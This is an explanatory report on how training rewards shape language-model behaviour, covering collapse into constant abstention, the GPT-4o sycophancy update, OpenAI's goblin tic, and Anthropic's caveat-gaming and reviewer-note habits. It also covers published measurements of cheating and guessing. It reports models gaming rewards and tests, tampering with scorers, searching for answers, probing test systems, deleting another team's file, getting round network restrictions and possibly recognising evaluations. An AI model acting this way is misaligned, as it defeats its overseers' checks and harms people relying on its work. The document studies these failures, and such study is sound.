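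On Llama, CalibraRL's advantage over the three-way reward came mostly from declining to answer more often, since right and wrong answers both fell by about 6 points. Qwen2.5-7B did improve, with the share of right answers rising from 38.3% to 40.0% and the share of wrong ones falling from 22.9% to 19.2%.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite's refusal to answer anything is an extreme case of a failure that Che and colleagues explain mathematically. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and a wrong answer costs 4.5 points. Answering everything loses 1.48 points per question on average, and refusing everything scores 0. The best policy answers only the easier half and averages 0.23 points. Training can settle on refusing everything instead, as follows:

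1. The model starts by answering nearly every question. The hard questions produce large losses, so training makes it less willing to answer.
2. The model uses largely the same parameters to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions. Its willingness to answer easy questions therefore falls too.
3. As answers become rare, so do the rewards that could show the model which questions are worth answering. The learning signal shrinks.
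4. The KL penalty, which should pull the model back toward its old behaviour, shrinks at the same rate.

The fourth step is the surprising one. Let $P$ be the probability of answering a question, $v$ the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ the log-odds under the reference policy, $\lambda$ the cost of a wrong answer and $\beta$ the size of the KL penalty. For one question, the push on $v$ is

$$P(1-P)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

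The factor $P(1-P)$ multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so a developer watching only that curve would see steady progress.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by having it choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. Across 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions made the model stop answering the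 easy ones.

The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, it lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering many of the questions again. The training mixtures were also designed to make answering everything a losing policy, which is necessary for collapse according to the theory.

Jha and colleagues' results fit that condition well. Granite, which got 46.8% of its answers right when it couldn't abstain, mostly refused to answer once the threshold reached 50%. Qwen, which got 67.5% right, still answered most questions at a threshold of 65%. But the condition isn't sufficient. One of Wei and colleagues' models, working without web pages, gave more wrong answers than right ones before training, yet it still answered a third of the questions after training on the three-way reward.

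*KARL* gives a simpler account of how the trap begins. Early in training, groups made up only of wrong answers and abstentions far outnumber those in which abstentions compete with right answers, so the model mostly learns to favour abstaining. *KARL* therefore first trains partly on right-or-wrong rewards, under which the model learns nothing from such groups. In a second stage, it rewards abstention only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. On Natural Questions, the model trained this way answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for the three-way reward. But if any sampled answer is right, this method penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer, so it still encourages some poor guesses.

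Che and colleagues' repair removes "I don't know" from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and it earns

$$r=2y+1-(c-y)^2$$

The model always answers during training, so it always gets a learning signal. After training, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold. The correctness term counts double here, but only once in Damani and colleagues' version. In their version, an honest model's average reward is $q^2$, which is almost flat near zero, so the model gains very little from improving an answer that is almost certainly wrong.

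On the same mixture that caused the collapse, the share of questions the small model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they didn't test whether the model can reliably report its confidence in words.

### Why hallucinations remain

Even the best of these models give wrong answers, partly because they misjudge how likely they are to be right. The three-way reward should make a model answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps. Two thirds of its answers were wrong, and it would have scored better by never answering.

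The larger model from He and colleagues did even worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. It got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. When it could choose which questions to answer, with accuracy targets from 10% to 90%, its accuracy was about 41 points below target on average, which implies that only about 9% of its answers were right. Training made it answer less often, but the answers it gave were hardly more likely to be right. The researchers note that errors on such questions more often reflect missing facts.

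These experiments are also limited because every reward needs a known right answer, or at least a label marking that there isn't one. Most advice, interpretation and prediction has neither, so a model's honesty there depends on how well habits learned elsewhere carry over. Zhang and colleagues found that how well they carry over varies even between sets of factual questions. A model they trained on TriviaQA gave more right answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions, but slightly more wrong than right on HotpotQA.

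Graders also make mistakes. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI grader with a simple rule-based one, the model stopped giving right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions. The rule presumably rejected right answers with unexpected wording, so that answering scored worse than abstaining. High penalties make this problem worse. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and the grader rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is always right averages zero, the same as one that always abstains.

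A lenient grader has the opposite effect. If it accepts one wrong answer in ten, then under the three-way reward a model with a 45% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. The AI grader that tested the models in *TIAR* matched human judgements only 82.3% of the time. Labels can be wrong too. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of their "unanswerable" problems and found about 13% faulty, so their training probably rewarded the model for refusing to answer some problems that had answers.

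Even with perfect grading, a model that learns to abstain more usually gives fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 50.5%. A developer who needs a helpful product will accept some errors to keep the right answers.

The experiments also score a single final answer, while many people ask chatbots for pages of text. A biography might make 50 factual claims. If each has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, the text has a 36% chance of containing no errors. Refusing to write it would be useless, so the model has to leave out or flag the doubtful claims, which these experiments didn't train it to do. Zhang and colleagues leave long texts to future work, and Che and colleagues didn't test refusals in free-form writing,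 so it is unknown whether the training helps there.

Better rewards could fix several of these problems. They can stop paying for guesses, avoid the collapse, make stated confidence more accurate, and perhaps score long texts claim by claim if graders become reliable enough. They can't supply a fact the model never learned. Wei and colleagues' results with and without web pages separate the two kinds of help:

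| Llama 8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no web pages | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Untrained, with web pages | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Three-way reward, no web pages | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Three-way reward, with web pages | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Web pages alone hardly reduced the model's errors, and the reward alone added no right answers. With both, the model gave far more right answers than with the reward alone, and fewer than half as many wrong answers as with web pages alone. A calculator or a database might help in the same way with other kinds of questions, but these experiments didn't test either.

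## What developers found in their own training runs

In the experiments described so far, researchers picked a reward to study its effects, but companies pick rewards to improve a product. They sometimes discover later that a reward taught their model something they didn't intend. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three such cases, involving user ratings, a chatbot "personality" and a reward for honesty.

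### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic was one of a series meant to improve the personality and helpfulness of its model, GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update and, in a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

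In the short post, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback, which users give before they know how the advice turns out. In a longer account, it added that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a blunt answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and the main reward scores the blunt one 0.4 points higher. Two changes each shift the balance by 0.25 points towards flattery. With a KL penalty of size $\beta=0.1$, the standard objective gives these results:

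| Changes included | Lead of the blunt answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 2% |
| One | 0.15 | 18% |
| Both | −0.10 | 73% |

Someone who tested either change alone would find that most answers were still blunt, and might well approve it.

It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the ratings to test it. The explanation is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues had found that people's judgements sometimes favour sycophantic answers. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

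### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the launch, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to the reward. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and also do well in the test. The test can therefore show that training raised the proxy reward, but not what is wrong with the proxy.

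Only people who talked to the model at length noticed a problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the A/B results, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic, but that management approved it because users in the A/B tests came back more often. If that is right, the company trusted a measure of engagement over the judgement of staff who had identified the fault before the launch.

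The Decoder also noted that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had problems with sycophancy too. The April changes therefore can't explain all of the sycophancy.

### Repairing a reward with another reward

Late on the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. It then changed its approval process. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

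OpenAI also changed the reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an average sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of prompts. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

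This is a large improvement, and the results from real conversations are especially useful because nobody selected the prompts. But they don't isolate the effect of the new reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The sycophancy score is also a proxy, so a model could lower it by dropping obvious compliments while still agreeing with users too readily. A test that detected only the compliments would miss the excessive agreement.

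### How a "Nerdy" reward spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much less harmful habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a reward for a style of conversation.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". For this personality, OpenAI instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave higher rewards to answers that suited the personality, and unintentionally rewarded mentions of goblins.

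In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That makes the word about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others. But this didn't prove that the reward was responsible, because instructions to be playful could have had the same effect without any special training.

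OpenAI therefore went back to answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward stood out from the other reward signals. It scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers to the same task was important. If answers to tasks about fantasy games both mentioned goblins more often and scored higher, a comparison across all tasks would have made goblins appear to raise the score even if they had no effect on it.

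The audit didn't test whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or the livelier writing that may have come with it. OpenAI could have checked by replacing only that word and scoring the answer again, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to change one feature at a time. The distinction hardly matters for the model's behaviour, because training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, but it does affect how to fix the problem. If the reward favours whimsical creatures in general, removing goblins may just lead the model to mention other creatures instead. OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

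### From one personality to every model

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if mentions tripled from 3 to 9 per 100 answers with the instructions, they might also have tripled from 3 to 9 per 10,000 answers without them.

A model uses largely the same parameters for all its personalities, so changing one affects the others unless something in training opposes it. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model gave harmful encouragement only to certain users because the others rewarded good advice. OpenAI's other rewards probably didn't penalise occasional mentions of goblins, so nothing confined the habit to the Nerdy personality.

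OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit further:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn it contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation.
5. Imitating the examples makes the model use the word still more readily.

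The fourth step matters most, because it lets the habit spread without the reward that started it. The examples aren't labeled to show that "goblin" was there to suit a nerdy character, so a model that imitates them may learn to use the word in any conversation, even if it never receives the Nerdy reward. Its own answers can then become examples for the next model.

GPT-5.5 seems to have learned to mention goblins in this way. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, yet it used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing these words. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may also have received the reward directly. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates the effect of the data from that of the reward.

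OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's reasoning version mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. The filter needed some care because most uses of "frog" referred to real frogs. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress creature mentions and published a command for users who wanted them back.

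The investigation was unusually successful because a computer can count how often the word "goblin" appears. A tendency to sound a little too certain could spread through the same loop, but it would be harder to detect because no single word identifies it.

### An honesty reward that produced caveats

In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with several rewards, including one meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic, the model kept gaming this reward by adding many disclaimers and caveats.

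Caveats presumably earned reward because they are part of honesty. But a caveat informs the reader only if it marks a claim that is more doubtful than the rest. If every sentence in a report has a caveat, the reader can't tell which sentences to check.

A simplified reward shows how a model could learn this. (The numbers are invented, and Anthropic's reward may have worked differently.) Suppose a report makes ten claims. The model is 95% sure of eight of them and 40% sure of the other two, and its confidence is accurate. The grader gives 1 point for each false claim that carries a caveat, and deducts $k$ points for each true claim that carries one:

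| Claims with a caveat | False claims marked, on average | True claims marked, on average | Score, $k=0$ | Score, $k=0.5$ | Score, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The two doubtful ones | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| All ten | 1.6 | 8.4 | 1.6 | −2.6 | −15.2 |

Adding a caveat raises the model's expected score if the chance that the claim is false exceeds $k/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the penalty for an unnecessary caveat divided by the benefit of a necessary one. If unnecessary caveats carry no penalty, the model scores best by attaching one to every claim. Right-or-wrong grading has a similar flaw because it doesn't penalize guessing.

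Deducting half a point for each unnecessary caveat produces the behaviour a reader would want. Deducting 2 points is too much, because the model then scores highest by presenting two claims that are probably false without any warning. The developer therefore has to get the penalty about right. The grader also has to be able to check which claims are true. Otherwise, it may treat any admission of doubt as a sign of honesty, which brings back the original problem.

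In the same period, the model also picked up a habit of writing notes to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Comments don't affect what a program does, so notes there can only influence someone who reads the code. Anthropic thinks the model learned the habit on tasks whose instructions did mention a reviewer and then carried it over to others, much as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

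Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible (the training tasks, with their tools and graders), and resumed from a saved version of the model that hadn't learned either habit. Unlike adding a penalty for caveats, going back removes the habit without creating a new score for the model to exploit. But it works only if someone notices the problem early. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, Anthropic didn't detect a tendency towards reward hacking until late in training.

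### A month of checking environments

The rollback dealt with a few environments, but by spring 2026 Anthropic was creating new ones faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment, and a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this, because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to hide what it is doing.

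For about a month starting in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments it used to train its commercial models. During the freeze, its engineers rebuilt the underlying software. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and each environment that needed fixing had to pass a new review before it could return to training.

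Broken tasks can be as harmful as exploitable graders. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and cheats in two attempts, both of which earn the reward. If the task is sound and half of the honest attempts succeed, 49 honest attempts also earn it, so cheating makes up about 4% of the attempts that training reinforces. If a missing file makes the task impossible to solve honestly, cheating makes up all of them. In Anthropic's experience, environments that allow cheating or can't be solved without it contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. Results from a model it deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments support this view.

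The 10% figure counts environments, not how often the model trained in them, and a wrong setting doesn't necessarily reward anything bad, so the figure doesn't mean that a tenth of the training rewarded cheating. However, the review missed some flaws. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both partly blamed training environments for security incidents that summer, in which their models got into outside computer systems. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that rewarded cheating "may have contributed".

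### Usability against caution in Mythos 5

Anthropic had a better chance to test cause and effect with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, because it trained two versions. One was trained partly in environments designed to teach it to respect limits. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned the reward only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get round the obstacle. The other version was trained without these environments and was penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions.

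Anthropic's employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and weak evidence suggested that the special environments made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version. OpenAI had likewise released a version of GPT-4o that people liked using, despite a faint warning.

Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out those environments. In a follow-up experiment, it resumed training from a midway version of the model, using a wider range of such environments. It then measured biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the midway version averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version trained on the wider range averaged 2.8.

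The Mythos 5 experiment is stronger evidence about cause than Anthropic's account of the honesty reward, because Anthropic compared models with and without part of their training. This comes closer to establishing what the training did than the goblin audit, which compared answers with and without a behaviour to establish what the reward favoured. The experiment was small, though, with 12 simulated scenarios and an AI model as the grader, and the penalty on clarifying questions may also account for some of the difference. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

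### What companies choose to publish

All of these accounts come from the companies that made the mistakes, and those companies chose what to disclose and when. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April, about two months after the rollback. The section on behaviour during training describes a review of several hundred thousand transcripts and includes some unflattering results. For instance, in about 0.05% of training episodes the model tried to get round network restrictions to download data that would let it take shortcuts, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. But in that section Anthropic didn't mention the rollback, the notes to the reviewer or the honesty reward. It described them publicly on 31 August, after the security incidents had drawn attention to its training.

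OpenAI likewise explained the GPT-4o update only after a public backlash, while the goblin story caused it little embarrassment. The public record leaves out failures that nobody noticed or that companies preferred to keep quiet. It also leaves out most rewards that worked as intended, since companies seldom investigate a success. We therefore can't estimate from three published cases how often rewards go wrong in commercial training. The cases do show that rewards meant to make models more pleasant, more playful and more honest went wrong at two leading companies.

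## Tests of released models

Outsiders can test a released model whether or not its developer wants the results known, and can give every company's model the same tasks. Many leading models now have public figures for cheating on tasks and guessing at facts, two faults that people blame on imperfect rewards.

### Gray Swan's count of cheating

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. To test for reward hacking, the company set 20 models to work as agents on ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data.

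*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent didn't need to fool a scorer for this to count as cheating, because free space was only a proxy for the goal of a cache that still worked for everyone.

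| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable parameters | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figure is an average over scenarios, so it can be low even if a model cheats often in a few of them. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gemini 4 Neon, the best of Google's models, scored 8.0%, which could mean that it always cheats in two scenarios or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so customers can check the scenarios that resemble their own work.

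The figures are also imprecise, because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. This leaves the order of the best few models uncertain, but it is too small to explain the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

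### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) watched for cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. None of its instructions encouraged cheating.

According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the cheating rates over 475 runs per model were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Some models searched the web for the answer, and some attacked systems that weren't the target. Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in these tests, the reverse of the order Gray Swan found. These tests used older models and different tasks, and either difference could explain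 the reversal.

AISI used another AI model to read the full record of each run and detect the cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They treat the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes. Cheated passes therefore made up about 15% of all runs, and honest passes made up 26.1%.

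Kouremetis then told the models to solve each task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. A stricter version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under the strictest instructions, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. Four models cheated more when given an instruction not to cheat. This increase may be due to chance, because each model attempted each task once per set of instructions, and one extra case among 23 raises the rate by more than four percentage points.

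### Counting without a judge

Human and AI judges can make mistakes when deciding whether an odd-looking step was cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting shortcuts in a set of programming tasks and automatically detecting when an agent takes one. This method detects only the planted shortcuts, so it misses any others an agent takes.

Another way to test a model is to give it a task it can't complete honestly. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while one of the tests expects 2 and 2 to give 5. The model should report the contradiction. Any program that passes that test violates the instructions, so researchers can detect cheating without judging the model's intent or reading its code.

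However, a model's cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't carry over to ordinary work. When a task can be solved honestly, a model that cheats only after everything else has failed will seldom cheat. The test is most informative about long or badly specified jobs, where agents do get stuck.

### Chess, and what "your ability" means

Small changes of wording can move these rates from one extreme to the other. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (November 2026) repeated a chess experiment by Dean Valentine with GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one that topped Gray Swan's ranking. Hoang told the model that this was an evaluation of its chess ability and that only a win would score. The model could run Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. It used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the program in its final output.

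Hoang doubted that this was clearly cheating, because OpenAI trains the model to use tools and the model might reasonably count them as part of its ability. He therefore linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition: what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention chess programs. The model then played five games without using Stockfish and lost them all.

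Five games is a small sample, since a model that used Stockfish 45% of the time would still get through five games without it about once in 20 tries. But Hoang also tried shorter wordings in ten games each, and those results make the effect of wording hard to doubt. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" in the original instructions cut the use of Stockfish to one game in ten, and three different one-line definitions each cut it to zero.

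With the definition in place, the model played honestly even though that meant losing. That counts against the idea that it will do whatever it takes to score, and supports Hoang's distinction between failing to infer a rule and knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long objected in a comment that anyone who wants to use AI safely has to know in advance that it will do what they mean. Hoang tested 41 variants to find the best wordings, but a user normally gets one attempt. Long's point seems more important in practice. The first instructions were ambiguous, and in all 20 games the model chose the interpretation that let it score.

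### Agents that see other agents cheat

An agent's teammates also affect whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and just over 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

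Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also persisted across problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

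These tests involved no further training, so no reward changed between conditions. A low rate for a model working alone therefore does not reliably predict how a large team of copies will behave.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The firm built the test because ordinary grading rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues also argue.

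Its best-known figure is the "hallucination rate", which has an unusual definition. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions}-\text{right answers}}$$

Two invented models show why this differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Each gets 100 questions:

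| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 24% | 29% | 60% |
| Model B | 20 | 32 | 48 | 32% | 62% | 40% |

Model A has the higher hallucination rate, yet it makes fewer errors, and its answers are much more likely to be right. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but doesn't measure how often that happens. It can even rise when a model improves. If model A learned the answers to ten of the questions it had declined, it would have 70 right answers, the same 24 wrong ones and a hallucination rate of 80%.

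In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Astra also got the second-highest share of questions right, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it resembles model A more than model B. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which means that Argon gave a wrong answer about one time in 25 when it lacked the right one.

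Rates from before late October 2026 aren't directly comparable with these because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or mistaken.

At the same time, the firm set the weights for its Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking of models. Out of 100 points, 10 depend on the share of AA-Omniscience questions a model gets right and 5 on avoiding hallucination. These weights are enough to make wild guessing lower a model's score on this part of the index. A model with 50 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions earns 5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, or 7.5 in all. If it then guesses at ten of the questions it had declined, with a 30% chance of being right each time, it ends up with 53 right, 32 wrong and 15 abstentions, and its score falls to 6.9. Under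 right-or-wrong grading, the same guesses would have raised its score. With an 80% chance of being right, the extra answers would raise the total to 7.6.

### Why a rate can't be traced to a reward

Set side by side, the two tests put the same companies in opposite orders:

| Model | Cheating (Gray Swan) | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 55% |
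| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% | 11% (Carbon), 4% (Argon) |

In the table, the model that cheats least also guesses most. A developer can evidently do well on one fault while doing badly on the other, so neither figure alone measures how well a model was rewarded overall. But the table is not evidence that reducing one fault makes the other worse, because it covers only a handful of models from three companies, and any difference between the companies could produce the pattern.

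The developers haven't published the rewards they used for these models, so the causes of their different results are uncertain. Astra's 59% could come from a reward that gave no credit for "I don't know", since experiments with such rewards nearly eliminated abstention. Gemini's low rates could come from a reward for abstaining. Other parts of training also affect how readily a model answers, including the examples it learned to imitate. Anthropic could learn something about causes from its two versions of Mythos 5 because it knew how their training differed, but outsiders usually get only one finished version of each model.

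The cheating rates of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% on the same 25 scenarios, so frequent cheating isn't an inevitable result of building a capable agent. It is harder to establish whether a low rate would hold outside the tests. Keeping the tasks private stops a developer from training on them, but a capable model may still recognise that it is being tested. A reward-seeking model that did so could score as low as an honest one.
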